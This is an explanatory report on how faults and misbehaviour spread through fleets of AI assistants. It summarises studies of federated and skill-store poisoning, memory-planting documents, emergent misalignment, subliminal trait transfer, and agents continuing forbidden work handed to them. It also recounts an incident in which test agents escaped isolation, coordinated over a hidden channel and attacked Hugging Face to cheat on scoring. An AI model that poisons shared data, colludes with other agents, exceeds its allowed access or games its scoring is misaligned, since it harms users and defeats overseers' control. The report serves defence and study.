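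Suppose voice control of a lock fails on one night in 1,000, and a town has 1,000 of these locks. If they fail independently, about one home has trouble on a typical night. If they all depend on one server that fails equally often, the long-run average is the same, but the whole town loses voice control at once about every three years. A helpline can handle one caller a night much more easily than 1,000 on the same night.

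On 19 October 2025, software at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, erased the internet address of a database service that many other services relied on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the error to a program that installs lists of addresses. AWS ran three independent copies of the program so that the service could survive the loss of one. One copy fell far behind and installed an outdated list over a newer one. It had checked at the start that its list was newer, but that was no longer true by the time it installed the list. Another copy then deleted the outdated list in a routine clean-up, which left no address at all. Engineers restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but knock-on failures lasted until the following afternoon.

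The backup copies protected AWS if one of them broke down, but they also made this collision possible, because the flaw was in how the copies worked together.

The outage also affected devices in people's homes. Chan (2025), in *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services*, reported that users complained their Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers had stopped working. Some owners of internet-connected beds found them overheating or stuck at an incline, according to The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leaves Eight Sleep smart beds stuck and overheating*, and many customers asked the maker for controls that work offline. The outage also gives the objection some support. AWS customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies, so how many systems fail together depends partly on what their designers choose to share.

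Such outages are not unusual. In August 2026, Google's home devices silently failed to respond to voice commands (Schenck, 2026, *Google Home devices should now be up and running again*). *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes that year's major cloud incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than to attacks.

Waymo's robotaxis stalled in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 for a different reason. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that the requests backed up, and some cars waited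 in streets that were already jammed. Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang's report from a city hearing, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (2026). Video at the hearing showed fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars.

As a hypothetical example of how a backlog like this grows, suppose the people who answer requests can handle 20 a minute and normally get five. If a blackout raises requests to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another ten minutes.

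Waymo says the same procedure had worked in smaller outages. Asking for confirmation probably makes a single car safer, but it can stop a fleet if all the cars ask in the same hour. The same could happen to home assistants that check with a data centre before unlocking a door. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that clearing such a jam may be hard for a system that treats each car as independent. Waymo's remedy also relied on the cars being connected. The company sent the whole fleet an update that tells each car about regional power cuts so it can cross dark junctions more decisively.

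### How fast users can change what they share

With most consumer assistants, an error learned in one home reaches others only if the maker's engineers miss it and include it in a new release, a process that probably takes weeks or months.

This slows contamination but doesn't prevent it. User ratings, for example, probably contributed to the flattery in the GPT-4o update. A long delay also makes it harder to work out which records caused a new fault. In prototypes like SkillClaw, a lesson can reach everyone by the next morning. Users of today's products therefore do change the assistant they share, but slowly, and their influence would become much more important if makers adopted such prototypes.

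### Whether good input drowns out bad

One careless or hostile home among a million might seem too few to matter. Whether it matters depends on how the fleet combines what it receives. Suppose ten phones each propose a change to one weight in a shared model. Nine propose 0.1 and one proposes 10. The plain average is

(9 × 0.1 + 10) / 10 = 1.09

so one phone has moved the result to almost eleven times what the others wanted. The median, which is the middle value, stays at 0.1. Capping every proposal at 0.5 before averaging gives (0.9 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.14. Engineers call methods like these robust averaging.

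They work well when the bad value is extreme. Suppose instead that seven honest phones send evenly spaced values from −0.3 to 0.3, which average zero, and three hostile phones all send 0.3.

| Proposals | Plain average | Median | Average after capping at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of 0.1, one of 10 | 1.09 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Seven honest, from −0.3 to 0.3, and three hostile, all 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

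None of the hostile values looks unusual, so the cap does nothing, and the median moves further than the plain average.

Attacks on language models can look more like the second row. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated federated learning of an 8-billion-weight model, with some participants training on harmful conversations. They then gave the shared model harmful requests and had another model judge whether its replies were safe. The usefulness score comes from a separate test of ordinary questions.

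| Malicious participants | Safety score (of 100) | Usefulness score (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 2.72 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 3.18 |
| 30% | 14.8 | 3.18 |
| 50% | 7.7 | 3.34 |

In this dataset, usefulness rose while safety fell sharply, so a maker who tested only usefulness would have seen an improvement. When the honest conversations came from another source, safety fell from 53.9 to 10.6 with 20% of participants malicious, and usefulness fell slightly.

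With 30% malicious participants, seven established robust averaging methods barely helped, giving safety scores between 11.4 and 20.6. Tao and colleagues did much better with a small detector that recognises malicious updates from the pattern of weight changes. Three versions scored between 66.0 and 77.1. They trained the detector beforehand on labelled examples of malicious and harmless updates, so it may do worse against an attack that looks different from those examples.

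A share of 20% is hard to imagine in a large fleet, since it would take 200,000 hostile homes in a million. But harmful examples can also come from people who mean no harm, such as someone who pastes in an abusive message to ask for advice. *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this unintended data poisoning. When 40% of the training examples in its simulation were harmful, a program that kept rewording a harmful request succeeded in 77% of its attacks on the resulting model. A small filter on each device, which replaced harmful examples with refusals, kept safety close to that of a model trained centrally on clean data. The share of harmful examples from real users is probably far below 40%. The paper cites earlier research in which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to damage a similar kind of preference training, but that poisoning was deliberate.

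Robust averaging also has drawbacks. It can ignore the one home with a rare boiler because its updates are unusual, yet rare cases are among the best reasons for sharing what assistants learn. It also conflicts with plain secure aggregation, because a server that sees only the total can't calculate a median or inspect anyone's update. Each phone could limit the size of its own changes, but a hostile phone could ignore the limit. Training in protected hardware might ease the conflict, since a published program could check each contribution without showing it to the company.

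### Poisoned records in a skill store

A language model that writes skills from users' records looks for a pattern that seems to explain why tasks succeeded, rather than averaging the records, and a few records can be enough to supply that pattern. In August 2026, Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested this on SkillClaw and another system, Trace2Skill, in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*. Their attacker could read published skills and contribute session records like any other user, but couldn't edit the skill store.

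The researchers tested harmless stand-ins for four kinds of damage, such as leaking passwords and switching off security checks, and never carried any of them out. They counted an attack as successful if the behaviour appeared in the text of the new skill. When three of the 30 records in each batch were poisoned, the attack succeeded in 546 of 600 attempts on SkillClaw (91.0%) and 369 of 600 on Trace2Skill (61.5%). The rate on SkillClaw ranged from 70% to 100% depending on which language model wrote the skills.

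| Poisoned records | Records in the batch | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 of 5 |

The success rate was 20% with one record in 30 and 88% with three in 100, although the shares are about the same. The number of records that agreed with one another mattered more than their share of the batch. A larger fleet therefore wouldn't necessarily be safer, because an attacker might need only three accounts, which are far easier to create than 200,000.

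These rates may overstate the danger. Chen and colleagues switched off two optional quality checks in SkillClaw, and text in a skill does no damage until an assistant acts on it. In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tried the same attack nine times on Trace2Skill, and the system rejected it every time. If the true success rate were 61.5%, the chance of nine failures in a row would be about 1 in 5,000, so the two teams' set-ups or definitions of success must have differed in some important way. Of the 36 attempts in *SkillPoison*, which covered two kinds of attack and two systems, 24 were rejected, nine left only part of the intended behaviour in the skill, and three fully succeeded.

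Zhang and colleagues then built an attack that needs no malicious records. It selects real records of tasks done correctly, in which some behaviour was right for the circumstances, and adds notes that credit the behaviour. This leads the system to write a skill that omits the circumstances, and it worked in 95.71% of cases. For example, a home assistant might rightly skip a confirmation because the owner was standing at the door, but the shared skill might include skipping the confirmation without that condition.

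One possible defence is to check who supports a lesson before sharing it. In a pilot test, Chen and colleagues accepted a new pattern only if it came from at least three users and three distinct groups of records, with no group in the majority. This blocked all 25 attacks from a single group and let through the one legitimate pattern they tried. An attacker with several convincing accounts might still get through, and the rule would also block a lesson from the only home with a rare boiler.

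### Mistakes that travel without an attacker

People often give instructions that are right for them but wrong for others. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied what happens when an assistant stores such instructions where it can use them for someone else. In one example, a user explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the assistant stores this. Another user then asks how many patients there were last year, meaning the calendar year, and the assistant answers two instead of zero.

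The researchers wrote 34 reasonable instructions of this kind and paired each with up to three related tasks that the assistant could do correctly without it. The instructions covered meanings of words, ways of processing data, such as rounding, and ways of working, such as leaving out messages that contain web links. Once an instruction was in shared storage, it changed the outcome in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the set of tasks. The researchers chose pairs that might clash, so these rates don't show how often ordinary users mislead one another. The assistant also ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

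Cleaning the records before storing them reduced the problem, but by very different amounts.

| Shared material | Affected runs before cleaning | Affected runs after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace conversations | 57% | 6% |
| First hospital database, with past solutions in code | 71% | 33% |
| Second hospital database, with past solutions in code | 60% | 41% |

The cleaning program removed the user's explanation but left the stored code unchanged, and the code still followed the old instruction. Shared skills for a home assistant could easily have the same weakness if they include small programs as well as text. In the first hospital database, 98% of the failures before cleaning were confident wrong answers, and in the other 2% the assistant gave no answer. A user would have had little reason to report most of these failures.

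It is more alarming when an assistant retrieves someone else's password. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested assistants with a memory store containing 763 logins that belonged to 99 simulated people. For 84.7% of the apps a task required, the notes the assistant retrieved included somebody else's login, but the assistants almost never used it. One model used another person's login in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user.

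Misuse became common in a deliberately difficult test, where the user's own login was missing and the only one available looked like theirs. Each of seven models used the wrong person's account in 28 to 33 of its 35 runs, and changed something in it in four to 15. Writing the owner's name into each note reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to one, but each model also completed three to five fewer tasks successfully when the notes were correct. Much of the misuse returned when a note named the wrong owner. Storing each user's notes separately avoids the exposure altogether, but then users can't benefit from each other's notes.

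An assistant can also treat a user's mistake as knowledge. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, describe assistants that save a user's claim and treat it as trusted information in a later chat. If someone wrongly believes that their boiler needs no servicing, the mistake affects one household when the assistant's memory is private, but a shared memory could turn it into advice for everyone with the same model.

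### Faults that release tests can miss

Makers test their models before release, and after a failure like GPT-4o's they add tests for what went wrong. This surely catches many faults, but testers have to know what to look for, and two findings about how models learn show why that is difficult.

Training an assistant on one narrow kind of bad example can make its behavior worse more broadly, even in subjects the examples never touched. This is called emergent misalignment. Engineers who train an assistant on new cooking conversations will naturally test its recipes, but may miss problems elsewhere. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect first appeared in 2025 in models trained to write insecure code. It largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course, so the apparent purpose of an example matters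 as well as its content.

The effect can be large. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models, each trained to misbehave in one field. On questions outside those fields, the medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. The effect also varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the training helped predict which questions it would later answer badly.

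In the experiments in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, spreading a fixed amount of bad training data over more subjects made the misalignment worse. This is worrying for fleets, whose users ask about all kinds of subjects. The experiments also point to a possible remedy: blocking a pattern of internal activity that the model already had, during training, reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

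The exact percentages deserve caution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate changed substantially when researchers had a different judge score the same answers or changed the threshold. The usual test also does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability, and researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. Most of these experiments use training data made up of bad examples, whereas a maker's data would normally contain a few bad examples among many good ones.

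Subliminal learning makes another check, reading the training data, less reliable. A model can pass a trait to another model through data unrelated to the trait. In the original demonstration, a model that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. The lists never mentioned owls, so filtering out mentions of owls would not have prevented this.

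Researchers have since passed more serious traits from one model to another. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) started with a model that cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Models trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training. In another test, the first model answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. The second model learned to do this for 23.5% of such questions and never did it for men's names, although its training data contained neither names nor French. The second model always showed the trait less strongly than the first, and one skill did not transfer when the second model trained only on the first model's text, without the probabilities behind each word.

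A student model picks up its teacher's preferences more readily when the two are closely related. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much more likely a student became to name its teacher's favourite animal, and counted a transfer when the result exceeded that of every comparison model. In one family of small models, transfer occurred in 97% of runs when teacher and student started as the same model, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and received their training data in a different order, transfer occurred in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. A shared starting point is therefore not strictly necessary, although earlier work had suggested it was, but the effect is usually weak without one.

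Some traits don't transfer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that training on summaries passed on a preference for whales almost every time but did not pass on a preference for giraffes. The paper also presents a method that can detect and prevent transfer without harming task performance.

Kim and Choi (2026) report in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that an AI judge can pass on a trait through its scores alone. The effect vanished when they removed the difference between the judges' scores. They also detected no transfer from judges that had the same preference but were trained on different data or built from a different model.

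For a fleet, this matters most when a maker trains the next version of a model on conversations with the current one, because the two models are closely related. A small model in a speaker, trained to imitate a larger model of a different design, should pick up less. What users type or say can contaminate training in more ordinary ways, but not in this one, because it isn't a model's output.

### Can a pool that accepts only improvements get worse?

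If a system like SkillClaw accepts a new skill only when it scores higher than the old one, the pool of skills should only improve on the tested tasks, provided that a lucky run doesn't decide the comparison. The skills may still get worse in ways the score doesn't measure.

Suppose a fleet's door-unlocking skill always asks the user to confirm. Out of 1,000 commands, the assistant mishears five, and the users catch all five when it asks. Another 50 lapse because nobody answers, and the remaining 945 succeed. A new version skips the question, so 995 commands succeed and the assistant unlocks five doors by mistake. The success rate has risen from 94.5% to 99.5%, so the pool accepts the new version. In a million homes that each give one such command a day, the assistant would unlock 5,000 doors by mistake every day.

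Tests have already produced faults that a system counting only finished tasks would record as improvements. In the password experiments, 29 runs passed the official check while the assistant was using another person's account. In one of them, it bought the right earbuds with that person's saved card and passed all nine tests. In Chen and colleagues' study, an assistant with a poisoned spreadsheet skill completed 20% of normal tasks, compared with 18% for an assistant without any skill.

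Scoring mistakes as well as successes would help. If each success earns one point and each mistaken unlocking loses c points, the old skill scores 945 and the new one 995 − 5c. The pool keeps the old skill whenever c is more than 10, and most people would surely give up more than ten convenient unlockings to prevent one mistaken one. But somebody has to think of this penalty and put misheard commands into the test. If the penalty is too high, the pool can also reject harmless improvements.

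Later evidence may not correct the error. Chen and colleagues point out that once a bad skill guides other assistants, they will repeat its behaviour, and their sessions will seem to confirm it independently. They ran only one round of updates, so they didn't measure this. With the door skill, the next night's records would contain thousands of sessions in which an assistant successfully unlocked a door without asking, and hardly any in which asking caught a mistake.

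## What happens when assistants influence one another

Contagion occurs when an assistant encounters unwanted content or conduct, adopts it and passes it on. Suppose a party invitation contains a planted instruction to leave the back door unlocked on Saturdays. A home assistant reads the invitation and saves the instruction as a family preference. Later it copies the instruction into directions it writes for two other families, whose assistants save it too. This is contagion rather than contamination because nobody has altered a shared model or skill store. Contagion stops at an assistant that ignores the instruction, or saves it but never writes it into anything another assistant reads.

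### How many cases each case causes

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further cases that one case causes. Epidemiologists usually estimate it from three things, according to Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*: how often people meet, how likely a meeting is to pass the disease on, and how long someone stays infectious. For assistants, the equivalent is

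R = contacts per day × chance of adoption × days until correction

If an affected assistant reaches five others a day, each has a 10% chance of adopting the behaviour, and correction takes three days, R is 5 × 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. Cases grow, because 100 of them cause 150 more, and those cause 225. If somebody corrects each assistant within one day, R falls to 0.5, and a single case leads on average to

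1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2

cases in total, including itself. At an R of 0.9 the total would be ten.

These are averages, and chance matters a lot at the start. With an R of 1.5, about 42% of outbreaks that begin with one assistant would die out by themselves, assuming the number of further cases each assistant causes follows a Poisson distribution. A few incidents that die out therefore don't prove that R is below 1.

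### Where the disease model fits badly

Even for diseases, R depends heavily on the setting. Delamater and colleagues cite a review that found plausible values for measles ranging from 3.7 to 203.3. An assistant that handles a wedding planner's email has far more contacts than one that runs the lights in a holiday cottage, so an average over both describes neither well.

Copies of one model also tend to respond alike. A 10% chance of adoption could mean that one assistant in ten accepts any given message, or that every assistant accepts the same one message in ten. In the second case, most messages don't spread, but those that are accepted spread with an R of 5 × 1 × 3 = 15. A test that reports only the average would not show this difference.

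A maker can send one fix to a whole fleet of assistants overnight, while no health service can treat a whole population that quickly. But clearing an assistant's memory doesn't make it immune, so it can pick up the same instruction again from the same file.

Contagion is also easy to confuse with a common cause. If 200 assistants start doing the same odd thing, the behavior may have spread between them, or they may all have read the same web page. Investigators need records of what each assistant read, and when, to tell which happened.

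### Taking over another agent's work

Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent measured something close to the chance of adoption. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes RogueHandoff-20, a test in which one AI agent takes over a task that another left unfinished. Each of its 20 scenarios, which cover matters such as refunds, medical messages and software releases, includes an action that the rules forbid.

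The team ran every scenario three ways. In the first, the agent got a legitimate task. In the second, someone asked it directly for the forbidden action. In the third, it received a record of another agent's work that stopped just before the forbidden action, followed by the single instruction "Continue". A modified model with weakened refusals produced these records. The table shows how often each of four model set-ups carried out the forbidden action.

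| Model | Legitimate task | Direct request | After taking over unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Harmful acts were rare in normal tasks (0 to 5%) but common after a takeover (40 to 95%). GLM-5.3 Flash carried out the forbidden action in two of 20 scenarios when someone asked for it, but in eight of the 20 when the action looked like work already under way. A maker who tests only direct requests would therefore underestimate how often a model takes such actions.

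How far the earlier agent had got also mattered. When GLM-5.3 Flash received only part of the record, it did harm in six of the 22 runs where the record ended at a complete tool call, and in none of the 38 where it ended in the middle of text or reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Flash did no harm with partial records, but it didn't fix anything either. All 60 of its runs timed out or ended with the task unresolved.

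Wu and colleagues recommend that an agent check its authority again before acting on inherited work. For example, a car assistant might hand over an "arriving home" routine whose next step is to open the garage. The home assistant would first check whether the person in charge of the garage wants it open now, even though the routine is half finished.

RogueHandoff-20 shows that agents are susceptible to unsafe work handed to them, but it doesn't show that the problem can spread on its own. The researchers supplied the unsafe work, and no affected agent had to find another agent and pass the work on. They also ran each scenario only once per condition. Zero harmful acts in 20 normal tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

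### Bad company in conversation

Agents can also influence each other just by talking. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, had language models play over 3,500 games in groups of three. In each round, the players talked, then chose whether to cooperate or exploit the others. Before and after each game, the researchers asked one ordinary player yes-or-no questions to measure traits such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). They scored each trait from 0 to 100.

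In some games, all three players had the same neutral instructions. In others, one of the ordinary player's opponents was told to be kind and the other to win by any means, including lying. Llama 3.3's agreeableness fell by 17 points after the neutral games and by 32 after the mixed ones. DeepSeek-V3.2's Machiavellianism rose by 14 and 25 points respectively. But Qwen2.5 mostly became less antisocial, and gpt-oss-120b changed little or became more cooperative.

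IBM's researchers call this "misalignment contagion", but some of it probably isn't contagion. Several scores worsened even without a malicious player, and the researchers told every player that it was competitive, so the game may have changed the answers. The extra change in the mixed games is better evidence that one player influenced another. Questionnaire answers also don't show how a model would behave in a home, and the study didn't test whether an affected player would then affect others.

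Reminding the models of their original instructions before every turn often made matters worse. With these reminders, Llama's agreeableness fell by 46 points. When the reminders also included attitudes Llama had expressed before the game, such as valuing kindness, its agreeableness fell by only 6 points.

*Mind Viruses* (2026) also covers the third step. In its experiments, agents used ordinary messages to persuade other agents to adopt an idea or goal, and saved it in files that outlasted the conversation. The ideas did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about them. Such warnings are easy to add, but Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which defences against instructions that spread between agents also made the agents worse at working together.

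### Documents that carry instructions into memory

Researchers have simulated contagion between agents since at least 2024. In Agent Smith, a study described by Wu and colleagues, researchers put a manipulated image into one agent's memory, and the image spread through a simulated population as agents met in pairs. Unlike those agents, most home assistants aren't in direct contact, but their owners send each other documents, which could carry a fault from one assistant to another.

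A document can affect an assistant's behaviour long after the assistant has read it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested documents designed to plant false notes about a user in an assistant's memory, such as a preference for a particular brand of drink. GPT-5.5 saved the planted notes in up to 99.8% of tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 15 of the 200 that concerned actions. With one type of memory software, the documents changed the assistant's behaviour in 41% to 74% of tests, depending on the model.

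Deleting a planted note may not stop its effects. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five memory systems over long series of tasks, and all five could keep planted content and act on it later. If an assistant acts on a planted note and then records what it did, that record can have the same effect as the original, and someone who deletes only the original would wrongly think they had fixed the problem.

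These two studies followed one assistant at a time. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examines people passing documents between assistants that had private memories and no direct connection. The researchers simulated 36 groups of three to 12 people, some of them colleagues and others friends planning a party or running a home. They planted harmful text in one document and tracked it from document to memory to the next document. They also simulated three larger groups of 30, with three planted documents each.

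| Model | Assistants affected, small groups | Chance of adopting the content after reading it | Assistants affected, groups of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 69% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 76% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 94% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 90–100% |

In the larger groups, each assistant affected early on passed the content to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. This average (R) later fell below 1, mainly because few unaffected assistants remained. More than half of the affected assistants passed the content to nobody, while the most active fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. One document kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps and reached 14 assistants directly. Resetting the assistants' memories would not have ended that outbreak while the document stayed in use.

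This is the best evidence so far that contagion can sustain itself between separate personal assistants, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers tuned the planted text separately for each model, which took 4,002 trial jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. In the main experiments, the spread also relied on an outside service under the attacker's control, so a maker could block that route by limiting which services an assistant may contact.

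Other defences look practical too. A program that checked notes before the assistant saved them caught every harmful note from the main attack, but wrongly flagged four of 24 harmless ones. Checking the most widely shared documents first would also make sense, since a few of them did much of the damage.

Early signs of the problem have appeared outside such studies. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts with planted instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It also cites an OpenAI report that self-copying instructions emerged while the company was training its models against attacks, but had no effect outside simulated tools.

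### The Hugging Face incident

The main real case of agents joining in other agents' misconduct occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator, about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that they did so mainly to find out how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on it.

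Agents joined the attack quickly once it began. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been active on the message board for at least four hours took part. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. METR found that they joined anyway because they expected it to help everyone on the board cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

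That 90% applies only to the 533 agents that had already found the board and stayed on it, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. OpenAI had accidentally given many of the 533 impossible tasks, and so a common reason to cheat, which makes it hard to separate influence from shared motive. But methods clearly did pass between agents. After one agent found a way to attack Hugging Face and another confirmed on the board that it worked, hundreds dropped other projects to use that method.

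The agents had orders to hack, ran for days and could all gain from the same trick, whereas home assistants mostly get short, feasible requests from people with separate aims. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators. The agents turned a service for installing software into a message board, so in homes too, a list of official messaging features won't reveal every channel between assistants.

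### Worse results with nothing passed on

A group of assistants can produce bad results even if none of them adopts anything from another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios involved people sharing something limited, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. Teams whose agents could message each other did worse than the single agent in all four settings.

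In the food orders and group bookings, one person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish so that the group stayed within its spending limit. The single agent honoured such requests about twice as often as the teams. In 94% to 99% of completed team orders and bookings, the agent that finalised the order had been sent the request, but it had the message in view when finalising in only 47% to 67%. It often finalised the order before the message arrived. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Claude Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they reran the cases without the block.

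When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents instead interfered with each other, stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run.

Separate agents can do better than a single agent. With clear instructions about urgent patients, Opus 5 teams at the simulated clinic booked patients successfully in 95% of cases, compared with 84% for the single agent without those instructions. The clinic's Opus 5 teams had done better without messaging (81%) than with it (70%), probably because they could still read shared patient notes. A single agent has to see everyone's requests, which colleagues might accept more readily than neighbours would.

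Assistants that each make a sensible choice for their owner can together overload a local electricity supply. Suppose 100 electric cars on one estate each need two hours of charging at 7 kilowatts, and cheap electricity runs from midnight to six. If every assistant starts charging at midnight, the cars draw 700 kilowatts at once, which overloads a supply limited to 400. Spreading the charging evenly over the six hours would reduce the draw to about 233 kilowatts.

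Experiments with simulated drivers show how similar models can make this worse. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of a small GPT model choose between two identical roads day after day. If n of the N drivers take a road, the trip takes

20 + 80 × n/N minutes

so an even split gives everyone 60 minutes. When the agents heard each day which road had been less crowded, the average was 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many other drivers might switch to that road, nearly all the agents avoided it, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Few did, even after 100 rounds.

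Groups of people who got the same warning stayed close to an even split. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, because people took the road the agents avoided. Claude Haiku and Gemini shifted in the same direction as the GPT model but didn't get stuck on one road. Real drivers also have different destinations, which should spread them out somewhat.

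Small differences between assistants can keep them from all making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents chose between a server that could complete six jobs and another that could complete two. When Claude Haiku 5.5 agents learned that the larger server was working again, all nine chose it, so only six jobs got done and the smaller server stood idle. In tests with GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, giving each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, spread the requests and got more jobs done. A carmaker could spread demand more directly by having each car wait a random time before it starts charging.

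### Which channels exist between consumer assistants

Assistants in different homes seem to have few direct ways to communicate today, but they can leave things for each other to read in shared places such as email, calendars and documents. Paliskara and colleagues point to group orders on the delivery service DoorDash, which several people's agents can add to. Smart speakers could also pick up another assistant's voice, with the same risk as picking up a command from the television.

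New products are giving assistants more ways to contact one another. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a personal assistant that people can reach through WhatsApp and that keeps each user's data on a separate virtual machine. Meta's *Conversations 2026* (2026) announced AI agents that answer customers on WhatsApp for businesses. If a personal assistant can message a restaurant there for its user, it may well be messaging another AI. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that other services are preparing for large numbers of agents trying to get tickets and other goods. That many agents could cause trouble even if none influences another.

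Muse requires approval for more sensitive actions. Meta's executives told Axios that asking people to approve every small step can lead them to do so by reflex. Requiring approval can stop a harmful action, but it won't necessarily stop an assistant from saving a planted note or copying it into a document, since both look like routine work.

A fault can spread even between assistants that rarely make contact, if it goes uncorrected for long enough. Suppose an affected assistant shares one document a week, there is a 35% chance that the document carries the instruction and the next assistant adopts it, and nobody checks the notes for 30 days. Then R is 1/7 × 0.35 × 30 = 1.5, the same as for the assistant that reached five others a day and went uncorrected for three days. The outbreak would still grow, though much more slowly. If owners reviewed their assistants' notes every week, no case would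 last more than seven days, and R would be at most 0.35.

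## What oversight requires when devices keep changing

Overseeing an assistant requires noticing a fault, tracing it to a cause, stopping it and undoing its effects. A company can do some of these without the others. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days and withdrew the update about a day later, but it never established how much the thumbs-up ratings had contributed.

Frequent updates make all four harder, because the assistant that engineers examine on Friday may differ from the one that failed on Monday. If a home assistant starts unlocking the back door without asking, the cause could be a note in its memory, weights trained in that home, a shared skill or the maker's central model.

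| | Memory | Local weights | Shared skill | Central model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The family sees the door open or finds the note | The family sees the door open, but the maker may see nothing | The maker can compare reports from many homes | The maker can compare reports from many homes |
| Trace | Read the note and look up where it came from | Test the copy against an earlier one | Read the skill and the sessions behind it | Compare releases, though rarely down to one record |
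| Stop | Delete the note or turn memory off | Switch to the original model | Withdraw the skill from the store | Send requests to the previous model |
| Undo | Also remove summaries and copies made from the note | Restore an earlier copy and lose later learning | Also repair skills that grew out of it | Retrain without the bad material |

Local weights are the hardest to oversee because the family can see a fault but can't tell what caused it, and the maker, who could test the weights, may not know that anything is wrong.

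### Why testing before release is not enough

If 100 million people each have five interactions a day with an assistant, and it makes a serious mistake once in a million interactions, those 500 million daily interactions will include about 500 serious mistakes.

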